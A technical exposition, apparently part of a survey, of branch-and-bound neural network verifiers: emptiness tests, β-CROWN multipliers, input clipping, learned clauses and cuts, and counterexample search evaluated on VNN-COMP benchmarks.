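When a linear program shows that a subdomain is safe or empty, Xu and colleagues' verifier runs the same test on the subdomain's parent. If the test shows that the parent is also safe or empty, the verifier discards everything below it. This may well happen, because the verifier had previously checked the parent only with bound propagation, which ignored the parent's split constraints.

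Suppose the splits at levels 5 and 8 of the tree contradict each other, and propagation misses this until the search reaches level 15. The empty subdomain at level 8 may then have 128 open descendants, and testing each one for emptiness takes 128 linear programs. The verifier can instead test one descendant and then its ancestors in turn until a test fails. This takes nine linear programs. The first eight show that the subdomains from level 15 up to level 8 are empty, which discards all 128 descendants, and the ninth fails at level 7.

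Xu and colleagues describe only the step from child to parent and don't say whether the verifier continues upwards. They call the heuristic effective, but their ablation study covers only slope optimisation and batching, so it is unclear how much the re-check speeds up the verifier. A failed check wastes the time spent solving one linear program.

### Putting the split constraints into the bound

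The β-CROWN method of Wang and colleagues makes bound propagation use the split constraints, so that it can close many empty subdomains without a solver. For each split ReLU with input z, it adds a term to f before minimising:

- if the split is z ≥ 0, the term is −βz;
- if the split is z < 0, the term is +βz.

Each multiplier β can be any nonnegative number. Inside the subdomain, every term is 0 or negative, so the new function never exceeds f there. Its minimum over the whole input region is therefore a valid lower bound for f on the subdomain. A positive β raises the function at inputs that violate its split, which should not count toward the bound because they lie outside the subdomain.

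β-CROWN makes only a small change to the algorithm. Bound propagation of this kind starts with a linear function at the output and rewrites it layer by layer until it depends only on the input. At each split ReLU, β-CROWN adds or subtracts a multiplier β from the coefficient of that ReLU's input. The verifier then adjusts these multipliers by gradient ascent to raise the bound, as it does with the slopes α. Wang and colleagues used 20 gradient steps.

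They also proved that, if the ranges of the hidden units are fixed, the best choice of α and β gives the optimum of the linear program with the same split constraints. A verifier that also optimises those ranges can do better than a linear program that keeps them fixed.

The modified two-ReLU network, with y = a − b, shows what happens on an empty subdomain. Take the true property "y is above −4", so f = y + 4. With both ReLUs on, f = 2s + 5. Write β₁ for the multiplier of a and β₂ for that of b. Adding the two terms gives

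2s + 5 − β₁s + β₂(s + 1) = (2 − β₁ + β₂)s + 5 + β₂.

Since s lies in [−4, 4], the lower bound is 5 + β₂ − 4·|2 − β₁ + β₂|.

| β₁ | β₂ | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 15 |
| 1,002 | 1,000 | 1,005 |

Without multipliers the subdomain stays open. If β₁ is 2 more than β₂, the terms in s cancel and the bound is 5 + β₂, which can grow without limit. Linear programming duality guarantees that the bound can grow this way whenever the relaxed constraints contradict each other. The verifier discards the subdomain as soon as the bound passes 0, which here happens before β₁ reaches 1, so it doesn't have to keep raising the bound or establish that the subdomain is empty.

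Twenty steps of gradient ascent may be too few to detect that a subdomain is empty, in which case the verifier splits it again. This takes extra time but can't lead to a wrong answer. Once every ReLU is split, only the multipliers remain to optimise and the problem is concave, so a line search will eventually push the bound of an empty leaf past any threshold. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that their verifier is complete without a linear-programming solver. They found that in practice most runs finish or time out before splitting every unstable ReLU.

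Their ablation study gives some idea of how much the multipliers help. The cleanest results come from the Deep network, where no run timed out. The table gives averages over 100 properties, from runs that did not optimise the ranges of the hidden units.

| What the verifier optimised | Branches | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes α only | 260 | 5.77 |
| Multipliers β only | 135 | 5.73 |
| Both | 100 | 5.22 |

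Adding β to α cut the number of branches by 61% but the running time by only 10%, probably because fixed start-up work takes up most of a five-second run. On the harder networks, the multipliers reduced timeouts from 6 to 3 of the 100 properties on Base and from 4 to 2 on Wide. The branch counts there are harder to compare, because a run that times out keeps adding branches for an hour.

Some of these savings come from subdomains that do contain inputs, because the multipliers raise the bound there too. The published counts don't separate these from the savings on empty subdomains.

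### Shrinking a subdomain with linear constraints

Recomputing the range of every hidden unit after each split takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues' verifier therefore computes the ranges once at the start and later updates only those of the ReLUs it splits. Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, uses the split constraints to tighten other ranges with little computation.

The verifier first turns each split into a constraint on the network's inputs. For each hidden unit's input z, it can reuse two linear functions from its first pass of bound propagation, which satisfy L(x) ≤ z ≤ U(x). Every remaining input must satisfy U(x) ≥ 0 if the split is z ≥ 0, or L(x) ≤ 0 if the split is z ≤ 0.

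Suppose the constraint is g·x + h ≤ 0 and the inputs form a box with centre c and half-widths ε. The smallest possible value of the left side is

g·c + h − Σ |gᵢ|εᵢ.

If this number is positive, no input in the box satisfies the constraint, and the verifier can discard the subdomain. For a single linear constraint, the test is exact and needs only one pass over the input dimensions.

If some inputs remain, "relaxed clipping" replaces the box with the smallest box that contains them. Zhou and colleagues work through an example with x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1]. The inputs of its two ReLUs are

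z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

and the property is f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) ≥ 0. Turning the first ReLU off requires x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ can be at most 1. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ must be at least 5/7.

In the original box, z₂ could be as high as 5, so the lower bound on f was −5. In the smaller box, z₂ is at most 5 − 5/7 − 7, or about −2.7. The second ReLU is therefore also off, f is 0 throughout, and the subdomain needs no more splits.

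Clipping also shows that a subdomain is empty if the lower limit of some input ends up above its upper limit. But the limits may not cross even when two constraints contradict each other. In the two-ReLU network, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1 are each satisfied by many inputs in the square, but no input satisfies both. Clipping with each constraint separately leaves both inputs between −2 and 1, so it doesn't detect that the subdomain is empty. Zhou and colleagues also give a sequential version, which applies each constraint to the box that the previous one left. If it starts with x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, it needs three passes over the two constraints before the limits cross.

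"Complete clipping" tightens the ranges of selected hidden units directly instead of shrinking the box. It uses one multiplier per constraint, much as β-CROWN does for the output. With one constraint, it finds the exact optimum by sorting at most one breakpoint per input. With several, it improves the multipliers one at a time and may not reach the optimum. This took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten simplex iterations.

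When the verifier splits the input region instead of ReLUs, the constraint comes from the output bound, and a subdomain is "empty" when it contains no unproved inputs. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and propagation shows that f ≥ 2x + 0.5. This bound's lowest value is −1.5, so the whole subdomain has not been proved safe, but every x above −0.25 has. If the verifier splits at 0, it can discard the right half without computing another bound.

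Zhou and colleagues counted the subdomains on three VNN-COMP benchmarks with input splitting. The method in the third row of the table clips the two children after a split instead of the parent before it. Times are totals in seconds.

| Method | lsnc: subdomains | lsnc: time | ACAS Xu: subdomains | ACAS Xu: time | nn4sys: subdomains | nn4sys: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million | 115 | 7.15 million | 281 | 4.44 million | 1,581 |
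| Relaxed | 92.4 million | 99 | 3.12 million | 151 | 2.69 million | 1,194 |
| Relaxed, after splitting | 66.4 million | 98 | 2.56 million | 150 | 2.30 million | 1,166 |
| Relaxed and complete | 5.3 million | 84 | 1.53 million | 169 | 2.14 million | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always gave the fewest subdomains, but it was the fastest method only on lsnc. There it reduced the number of subdomains by 96% and the total time by 27%, so each remaining subdomain took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys it visited 7% fewer subdomains than relaxed clipping after splitting but took 2.4 times as long. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, possibly on different hardware, so the comparisons among the three clipping methods are more reliable.

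The extra computation can determine whether a very large search finishes. On a control task for a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, using 2.63 billion subdomains, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, using 1.11 billion. On a harder version of the task, it finished within three days only with complete clipping.

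The gains were smaller with ReLU splitting. Across four image benchmarks, adding clipping to β-CROWN increased the number of verified properties from 334 to 351.

### Pruning before the bound is finished

Any choice of slopes between 0 and 1 and of non-negative multipliers gives a valid bound, so a verifier can discard a subdomain as soon as it finds a bound above 0, without optimising the bound further. Xu and colleagues' verifier does this.

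The saving depends on whether the verifier removes subdomains from a batch as soon as their bounds pass 0. Suppose 300 of 400 subdomains reach this point after two gradient steps and the other 100 need all ten. Running the whole batch to the end takes 4,000 subdomain-steps. Removing the 300 after two steps reduces the total to 1,600, of which 600 are for those subdomains and 1,000 for the rest. The time saved would be proportionally smaller, since a GPU may take almost as long to process 100 subdomains as 400.

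Stopping early is riskier when a subdomain's bound hasn't passed 0. More steps might push the bound past 0 and make a split unnecessary. If the bound would never pass 0, more steps only delay a necessary split.

### When an exact emptiness test is worth its time

An exact test costs time on every subdomain, including the many that aren't empty. Without one, the verifier may split an empty subdomain again and again. A test reduces the total time if

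cost of the test < (share of subdomains that are empty) × (subdomains saved per empty one) × (time to bound a subdomain).

The experiments of Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when solving a linear program for every subdomain would save time. On the easy and medium Base properties, BaBSR, the baseline that solves linear programs, took about 0.9 seconds per branch, while their own verifier took about 0.0046 seconds. To break even, each linear program would therefore have to spare the verifier nearly 200 other subdomains on average. If one subdomain in ten were empty, detecting each empty one would have to spare it about 2,000.

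The measured saving was much smaller. The verifier without the split constraints explored 4.4 times as many branches as BaBSR on the easy properties and 6.3 times as many on the medium ones, but was still 44 and 32 times faster, respectively. Neither verifier timed out on these properties, and both used essentially the same branching rule. The branch ratios overstate the value of detecting empty subdomains, because the split constraints in a linear program also tighten the bounds of non-empty ones.

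If propagation can't close a leaf, the search can't finish without an exact method, because no further split is possible. This supports Xu and colleagues' decision to use linear programs only for subdomains where propagation can make no further progress. Multipliers and relaxed clipping take little enough computation to use on every subdomain, even if they miss some contradictions.

The number of subdomains, which Ferrari and colleagues use to approximate bounding time, can be misleading on its own. On nn4sys, the method with the fewest subdomains was the slowest.

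Empty subdomains also slow the search more under some visiting orders than others. As the two-ReLU network showed, an order that favours very negative bounds can pick an empty subdomain before the one with the counterexample. Breadth-first search ignores the bounds, so it doesn't have this bias. A fair comparison of visiting orders should therefore use the same emptiness test for all of them.

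## Reusing a discarded subdomain to rule out others

A basic verifier doesn't record why it discarded a subdomain, so it repeats the work if another subdomain is safe or empty for the same reason. Several verifiers avoid this by recording which ReLU phases were responsible and using that record in the rest of the search.

### What one clause rules out

Suppose a verifier discards the subdomain with ReLU phases p, q and r. No counterexample has all three phases, so every counterexample satisfies "not p or not q or not r". This conflict clause holds across the whole input region, whatever the other ReLUs do, but it restricts only counterexamples. If the subdomain was safe and not empty, many harmless inputs may have all three phases.

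Clauses with fewer phases exclude more combinations of ReLU states. In a network with n ReLUs, a clause with c phases excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of the 2ⁿ on/off combinations. Duong and colleagues recorded clauses with 16 phases on average on a network with 62,464 ReLUs, and they point out that such a clause can exclude 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations. That is only one in 65,536 of all combinations, and no search would have visited most of the excluded ones one by one.

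To see what a clause saves, suppose the property is true and the verifier splits four ReLUs, a, b, c and d, in that order. If it can't discard any subdomain until it has split all four, the full tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 subdomains. A depth-first search first reaches "a on, b on, c on", splits d there and finds both children safe. This gives two clauses that differ only in the phase of d. Since d must be either on or off, a step called resolution combines them into "not a or not b or not c". The combined clause saves no work, because it covers only the subtree that the search has just finished.

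Suppose further analysis shows that neither proof used the phase of a. The clause then shrinks to "not b or not c". When the search later reaches "a off, b on", it can infer that c is off without splitting c. It never creates "a off, b on, c on" or its two children, and it doesn't need a separate subdomain for "c off".

| Clause from the first subtree | Combinations excluded | Subdomains processed |
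|---|---|---|
| not a or not b or not c | 2 of 16 | 31 |
| not b or not c | 4 of 16 | 27 |
| not c | 8 of 16 | 19 |

The clause is useful here because it sums up a subtree that took several subdomains to refute. If one bound computation were enough to discard any subdomain with b and c on, the search would have discarded "a off, b on, c on" that way, and the clause would have saved little work.

### Finding the phases responsible

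NeuralSAT shortens clauses by resolution. In an example from Duong and colleagues, vᵢ means that ReLU i is on, and the solver already has four clauses:

- not v₁, or v₂
- not v₁, or v₃, or v₅
- not v₂, or v₄
- not v₃, or not v₄

The solver turns v₅ off at its third decision and v₁ on at its sixth. The first three clauses then force v₂, v₃ and v₄ on, which violates the fourth. The solver starts from the violated clause and replaces each forced phase with the reason for it, which leaves the clause "not v₁, or v₅". It returns to the third decision, where v₅ is still off, and infers that v₁ must be off too.

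These steps are fast because they need no linear programming. But resolution uses only the logical constraints on the phases. If a linear program rules out a combination of 16 phases, finding which of them were responsible requires examining the arithmetic.

The version of NeuralSAT without restarts also learned clauses, so the 53% gain from restarts doesn't measure the value of clause learning alone. Allowing up to three restarts reduced the median number of decisions by 9%.

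Earlier solvers made less use of clauses. Reluplex traced a contradiction to the splits that caused it so that it could jump back several levels, but Duong and colleagues say that its successor Marabou did not exploit clause learning and that Planet's design gave up the benefit of it. *PICID* instead says that Planet looked for non-trivial clauses by repeatedly calling a linear-programming solver.

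Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCDCL*, use a method of this kind called elastic filtering, which dates from 1991 and which they took up after Planet's example. It gives every split constraint on an infeasible path a slack variable, which measures how far the solution may violate that constraint. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Minimise the total slack with a linear program.
2. Find the constraint with the most slack and set its slack to 0, so that it must hold exactly.
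3. Stop if the program is now infeasible. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The constraints with slack fixed at 0 contradict each other, so their phases form the clause. Each round requires solving another linear program, and Liu and colleagues found this was often slow. They moved the work to separate threads, which analyse only the most recent infeasible paths and put the clauses in a pool that all solver threads read.

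In one case study on a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, Marabou explored 179 states and DeepCDCL explored 17. DeepCDCL proved 47 more true properties than Marabou on ACAS Xu, but found counterexamples for six fewer false properties on MNIST. Liu and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to DeepCDCL staying in a subtree until it has refuted that subtree. The case study is a single hand-picked problem. DeepCDCL also simplified Marabou's data structures, so clauses may not explain the whole difference in solved problems.

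### Reading the clause off a proof

*PICID* describes a verifier that gets short clauses without solving the linear program again. When a linear program is infeasible, the solver can prove it with a weighted sum of the program's equations that contradicts the bounds on the variables. Only the bounds that appear in this sum are needed for the proof.

In the paper's example, the inputs i₁, i₂ and i₃ lie between 0 and 1. One ReLU receives i₁ − i₂, the other receives 2i₂ + i₃, and the output o is the second ReLU's output minus the first's. A counterexample needs o ≤ −2. For each ReLU, let a₁ and a₂ be its output minus its input, which is never negative and is 0 when the ReLU is on. Adding the network's equations with suitable weights gives

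i₁ − 3i₂ − i₃ + a₁ − a₂ + o = 0.

If the first ReLU is on, then a₁ = 0, and the left side is at most 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 − 0 − 2 = −1. It can't equal 0, so this case has no counterexample. Only the bound a₁ ≤ 0 came from a split, so the clause requires the first ReLU to be off. The clause would omit any other splits on the path, because the proof doesn't use their bounds.

If some of the bounds in a proof come from earlier deductions, the verifier looks up the proof of each deduction and repeats this until only splits and the original constraints remain. Before each step back, it removes deductions that the proof doesn't need. It also stores the clause for each deduction so that it analyses the deduction only once.

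The evaluation compared PICID with a version of Marabou that produces proofs in the same format. The next table covers true properties, and its times are averages over the problems solved by every Marabou and PICID configuration compared.

| Benchmark | Marabou: proved | PICID: proved | Marabou: seconds | PICID: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82 | 95 | 522 | 226 |
| Cersyve | 7 | 8 | 174 | 64 |
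| SafeNLP | 202 | 246 | 94 | 19 |
| MNIST | 165 | 209 | 343 | 75 |

PICID was between 2.3 and 5 times as fast on true properties. Its results on false properties were mixed, and on MNIST it found 25 counterexamples while Marabou found 36. PICID also changed how the solver chooses splits, so the table shows the effect of the whole redesign, not just the clauses.

### Using clauses in the next query

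Verifiers often receive a series of similar problems. For example, a program may search for the largest safe change ε to an image by running a binary search over ε and calling the verifier at each step. Elsaleh and colleagues keep the clauses from one call to the next.

A clause remains valid if the new problem's input region and set of forbidden outputs both lie inside the old ones, because shrinking the problem can't create a counterexample. A clause learned at ε = 0.05 therefore holds at 0.03, but it may be false at 0.08. The binary search moves in both directions, so each call can reuse clauses only from calls with a larger ε.

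The method stores the splits on an infeasible path as a clause unless an earlier clause already uses a subset of the same phases. At each subdomain, a SAT solver checks the current phases against the stored clauses and either reports a contradiction or infers further phases.

On an MNIST network, this reduced the average time to find the safe range from 316 seconds to 234 and raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. In a spacecraft docking test, a call that timed out split its input region in two and passed its clauses to both halves. The average time fell from 84 seconds to 44.

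The second result is surprising because the clauses took effect only 1.7 times per task on average. The baseline's two timeouts account for at most an eighth of the time saved. Part of the reason may be that a clause that takes effect near the root can remove a large subtree. A small saving may also let a call finish just inside its time budget, which avoids two more calls on the halves.

### Turning a clause into a cutting plane

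A clause like "not b or not c" has no effect until the verifier has fixed one of the two phases. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear constraint that tightens the relaxation, so it can raise a subdomain's bound even before either ReLU has been split.

BICCOS, the method in α,β-CROWN by Zhou and colleagues that turns safe subdomains into constraints, gives each unstable ReLU a variable z that is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. The relaxation also allows values in between. If the verifier has discarded a subdomain with a set P of ReLUs on and a set N off, the cut is

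(sum of z over P) − (sum of z over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of ReLUs in P. If ReLUs 1 and 3 can't both be off, this becomes z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1. The relaxation can then no longer use a point such as z₁ = 0.4 and z₃ = 0.3, even before the verifier splits either ReLU.

The cut may exclude real inputs, but only ones that the verifier has already proved safe. The new bound may therefore be higher than the true minimum of f. This doesn't affect the verdict, because any counterexample is still among the remaining inputs.

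Zhou and colleagues found that cuts taken directly from a path are useless in an ordinary search. Suppose the verifier splits ReLU 1 first and then finds "1 off, 3 off" safe. In the other half of the tree, z₁ = 1, so the resulting cut, z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, already holds. The three-phase clause in the four-ReLU tree has the same problem.

BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut:

1. Score each split on the path by how much it raised the lower bound.
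2. Keep every split whose multiplier in the bound is positive, since the bound depends on it.
3. Of the others, drop those with the lowest scores. The experiments used a 50% cut-off.
4. Compute the bound again with the remaining splits. If the subdomain is still safe, add the shorter cut.

The verifier can repeat these steps, but the experiments ran them only once per subdomain and only during the first 40 iterations of the search. BICCOS also merges cuts by adding them, which is again resolution in arithmetic form. For example, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 and z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0 sum to 2z₁ ≤ 1, so ReLU 1 must be off.

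Shortening took 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard problems. The next table lists the average number of subdomains for β-CROWN, which uses no cuts, and for the basic version of BICCOS. The first four rows are CIFAR-10 networks, and oval21 is a VNN-COMP benchmark.

| Problems | β-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 | 18,614 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 24,966 | 11,832 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 26,609 |
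| CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 | 9,804 |
| oval21 | 36,299 | 10,589 |
| TinyImageNet | 907 | 903 |

The average number of subdomains fell on eight of the ten problem sets tested and rose on two. The large increase on CNN-A-Mix-4 may come from harder problems entering the average, since BICCOS verified 55% of the images there and β-CROWN 51%. On TinyImageNet, BICCOS solved 140 problems instead of 135 and halved the average time. The number of subdomains hardly changed there, so fewer subdomains can't explain all of the speedup.

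Venus, a verifier from 2020, derived similar constraints from dependencies between ReLUs, not from discarded subdomains. In the earlier two-ReLU network, one such dependency is "if a is on, b is off". Each dependency is a two-phase clause, available before any branch fails. But Venus can't learn constraints from the search, and Zhou and colleagues say it also can't strengthen the ones it has. They gave BICCOS's cuts to the type of solver that Venus2, the later version, uses, and that solver was faster than Venus2 on all four benchmarks. They had to run BICCOS first to collect the cuts.

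### Lemmas from lookahead

A verifier that simulates splits before choosing one can also use the results to tighten bounds on other ReLUs, as Davis and colleagues do. Suppose the input y of some ReLU lies between −1 and 4, and simulating a split on another ReLU, r, shows that y is at least 0.2 if r is off and at least 0.5 if r is on. One of these cases must apply, so y is at least 0.2 and its ReLU is on. The verifier can fix that phase throughout the current subdomain, even if it then splits something other than r.

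The lemma adds almost no work beyond the lookahead. The simulations took 11% of the runtime on the hard instance mentioned earlier and 88% on the easy one. On one benchmark of networks used in computer systems, switching the lemmas off raised the average time from 115 to 148 seconds, with 80 problems solved either way. On another benchmark, the lemmas did not change the number solved.

Davis and colleagues used these lemmas only in Marabou, because they consider them unsound with α,β-CROWN's bounds, which can become looser after a split. That seems too strict, because if each case has a valid lower bound, the smaller of the two is valid for both cases together, however loose it is. If a split doesn't improve the range of y, the verifier could keep the old range.

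### Why the visiting order matters again

If subdomains share clauses or cuts, the order-independence result no longer applies. In the four-ReLU tree, the clause "not b or not c" saves a different amount in each order, although the property is true:

| Order | When the clause becomes available | Subdomains processed |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | before the search enters "a off" | 27 |
| Breadth-first, one at a time | after it has created "a off, b on, c on", but before it splits it | 29 |
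| Breadth-first, eight at a time | after it has split d everywhere | 31 |

Depth-first search works well for this because it completes a refutation early and can use the resulting clause in the rest of the search. Processing subdomains in a batch produces many clauses at once, but the search can't use them to rule out other subdomains in the same batch.

Zhou and colleagues chose breadth-first order in BICCOS because subdomains near the root have few splits, so their cuts are short and apply to more of the tree. The "BFS" in the function name Batch_Pick_Out_BFS therefore means breadth-first search in BICCOS, but it may not elsewhere. For the standard search without shared cuts, Zhou and colleagues say that depth-first order has a slight advantage in memory access. They don't report a run of BICCOS in depth-first order, so the benefit of their choice remains untested.

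BICCOS can also start by growing several shallow trees with different splits, since a cut from one tree is valid in all of them. In this phase it expands the subdomains with the highest lower bounds, the reverse of lowest-bound-first search. These are the closest to being proved safe, so they are likely to produce cuts soonest. After 2 to 10 seconds, it keeps only the tree it expanded most often.

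Thread timing also affects pruning in parallel verifiers. PICID's workers don't share clauses, so one may refute a combination that another has already ruled out. DeepCDCL's workers share clauses, but a clause may arrive before or after another thread enters the region it excludes. Two runs on the same true property can therefore build trees of different sizes.

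## Finding a counterexample and stopping

Pruning and learned clauses mostly shorten proofs that a property holds. When the property is false, the verifier's running time depends on where it looks for a counterexample and how it checks each candidate.

### Where candidates come from

The candidate counterexample that takes the least computation to find is a by-product of the lower bound. Ferrari and colleagues take the input that minimises the linear function at the end of bound propagation. Each pixel gets its largest allowed value if its coefficient is negative and its smallest otherwise. Their verifier then checks that input with one forward pass through the real network.

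In the two-ReLU network, the chord relaxation gives y ≥ −3.5 − s/8. Both inputs have a coefficient of −1/8, so the candidate counterexample is (2, 2), where the network outputs −4. If the property is "y is above −3.5", this output violates it and the run ends at the root.

A candidate counterexample doesn't have to satisfy the split constraints of the subdomain that produced it, because the property covers the whole input region. β-CROWN, for example, minimises over the whole region, so its minimiser may lie outside the subdomain. It is still a counterexample if the property fails at that input.

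Random sampling needs no relaxation, but it easily misses small regions. The inputs that violate "y is above −3.5" fill 1/128 of the square, so ten random inputs have a 7.5% chance of including one, and it takes 89 to reach an even chance.

Gradient attacks use the slope of f to improve a starting point. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly takes a small step that lowers f and moves the input back into the allowed region if the step has left it. Most verifiers restart it from many random points, because it can get stuck. In the two-ReLU network, the result depends on where the attack starts:

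| Starting point | Share of the square | Where PGD ends |
|---|---|---|
| s above 0 | 50% | (2, 2), where y = −4 |
| s between −1 and 0 | 22% | where it started, because y is constant there |
| s below −1 | 28% | (−2, −2), where y = −3 |

Only the first row gives a counterexample to "y is above −3.5". With ten random starts, the attack fails about once in a thousand runs.

Many tools attack the network before they try to prove the property. Ladner and colleagues describe several ways that tools in VNN-COMP 2026 combine the two steps. NNV first tests a fixed number of sampled inputs and tries to prove the property only if none of them violates it. Agate runs an attack and branch and bound in parallel.

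Attacks can also run during the search. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022) that α,β-CROWN starts PGD from the solutions its bounding step produces. These starting points change as the search goes deeper, whereas an attack run before the search has only the original region to work with.

### Checking a candidate

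The verifier has to run each candidate through the real network, because the relaxation may give it an output that the network never produces. Bunel and colleagues describe Reluplex's relaxation, in which the only upper bound on an unstable ReLU's output is the largest value it can take anywhere in the region. In the two-ReLU network, this allows a = 4 and b = 3 at any input, so a linear-programming solver could return (2, 2) with y = −7.

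This looks like a violation of the true property "y is above −5". In the real network, however, b receives −5 at (2, 2) and outputs 0, so y is −4 and the counterexample is spurious. The same input is a real counterexample to the false property "y is above −3.5", even though the relaxation gives the wrong value of y.

When a counterexample is spurious, other inputs in the subdomain may still violate the property, so the verifier splits the subdomain as usual instead of discarding it.

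The relaxation's wrong values can help the verifier choose a split. Here b is 3 in the relaxation but 0 in the network. Splitting on b prevents this error in both children, because the "off" child fixes b at 0 and the "on" child requires s ≤ −1, which excludes (2, 2). Both children may still produce other spurious candidates.

### When the run ends

As in the basic loop, the search stops when it finds a valid counterexample or the frontier is empty. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

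Many properties have several parts, and the stopping rule depends on how the parts fit together:

| Type of property | One part fails at some input | One part holds at every input |
|---|---|---|
| Every part must hold ("and") | stop: the property is false | go on to the other parts |
| At least one part must hold at each input ("or") | continue: a counterexample must violate all parts at once | stop: the property is true |

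Robustness of an image classifier is an "and" property. With ten labels, the correct one must score higher than each of the other nine, so a proof must establish all nine comparisons, while a counterexample has to violate only one. The YOLO object-detection benchmark in VNN-COMP has "or" properties, which require at least one bounding box to still predict the right object. A counterexample must therefore make every box fail on the same image.

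Checking the parts separately can't always prove an "or" property. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and the property is "x > −0.5 or x < 0.5". Each part fails for some x, but every x satisfies at least one. The verifier has to consider both parts together, for example by using the larger of the two margins as f.

If a verifier times out on one part of an "and" property, it can no longer prove the whole property, but it may still find a counterexample in another part. For example, if it can't settle the third of nine labels, it would do best to spend the remaining time attacking the last six, since proving them safe can no longer change the result.

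### Cut-offs in a mixed-integer solver

Some verifiers leave the search to a general-purpose optimiser. MIPVerify, a tool by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, writes the network as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output v, the program has a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

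v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ uδ, v ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ is 0, the first and third constraints force v to be 0. If δ is 1, the second and fourth force v to equal z.

By default, the solver looks for the exact minimum of f, which is more than verification needs. Suppose it has found an input with f = −0.3 and proved that f is never below −2. That input already disproves the property, but the solver would keep working to close the gap between −2 and −0.3.

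Two cut-offs prevent this. A solution cut-off stops the solver once it has found an input with f at or below 0. A bound cut-off stops it once its global lower bound is above 0. In the commercial solver Gurobi, these settings are BestObjStop and BestBdStop. The bound cut-off should be slightly above 0, because a bound of exactly 0 still allows an input with f = 0, which violates the property.

MIPVerify can also look for the misclassified input closest to the original image. The threshold is then the permitted change ε. If ε is 0.1, finding a misclassified input at distance 0.08 proves the property false, and a lower bound of 0.11 on the distance proves it true. If the closest misclassified input found so far is at distance 0.13 and the lower bound is 0.07, the solver has to continue.

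The verifier should run a solver's counterexample through the network too, because solvers accept small violations of the constraints. By default, Gurobi accepts a value of δ within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number. If u is 1,000, a ReLU that should be off can then output 0.01.

### How much attacks leave for the search

The benefit of counterexample-guided ordering depends on how many counterexamples remain to be found when the search starts. If an attack has already found most of them, even a perfect order can help find only the rest.

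VNN-COMP 2026 is a useful test because two of its tools never split a subdomain. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with bound propagation. SobolBox samples the input region evenly and improves the most promising points with standard optimisers. The next table shows how many counterexamples these tools and the winner, α,β-CROWN, found on selected benchmarks. A dash means the results have no entry for the tool.

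| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 127 | 126 | – |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logic problems) | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 45 | 0 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 38 | 35 | – |
| Traffic signs | 36 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | – |

Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and SuperSimple found 1,007, or 85% as many. Taking the better of SuperSimple and SobolBox on each benchmark raises the total to 1,072, or 91%. Attacks alone could evidently have found most of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples, though the results don't record when it found each one.

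Of the other 110, 45 are in SoundnessBench, a benchmark built with counterexamples deliberately hidden from PGD. Another 36 are in traffic-sign networks that round their internal values to +1 or −1. This rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere, so a gradient attack probably has no gradient to follow.

These 110 counterexamples make up only 3.5% of the 3,164 instances that α,β-CROWN solved. A better order could also have helped with some of the 209 it did not solve, though many of those properties may be true and so have no counterexample to find.

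The choice of benchmarks strongly affects these shares. SafeNLP accounts for more than half of the winner's counterexamples. On the other benchmarks, the attack-only tools found 410 of 520 counterexamples, or 79%.

Some benchmark designers remove images with easily found counterexamples in advance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer benchmark whose designers excluded every image that PGD could break in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark instead kept some breakable images, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof.

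The large gains of ABONN and Oliva are compatible with the competition's results, because they came from problems chosen to need splitting.

### An attack built on branch and bound

Zhang and colleagues used much stronger attacks on eight image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each. They attacked every correctly classified image with two forms of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove the remaining images safe. On two of the classifiers, at most one image remained undecided. The table shows the other six, with the counterexamples that two further methods found among the undecided images.

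| Classifier | Attacks broke | Verifier proved | Undecided | Mixed-integer solver found | BaB-Attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| B (MNIST) | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
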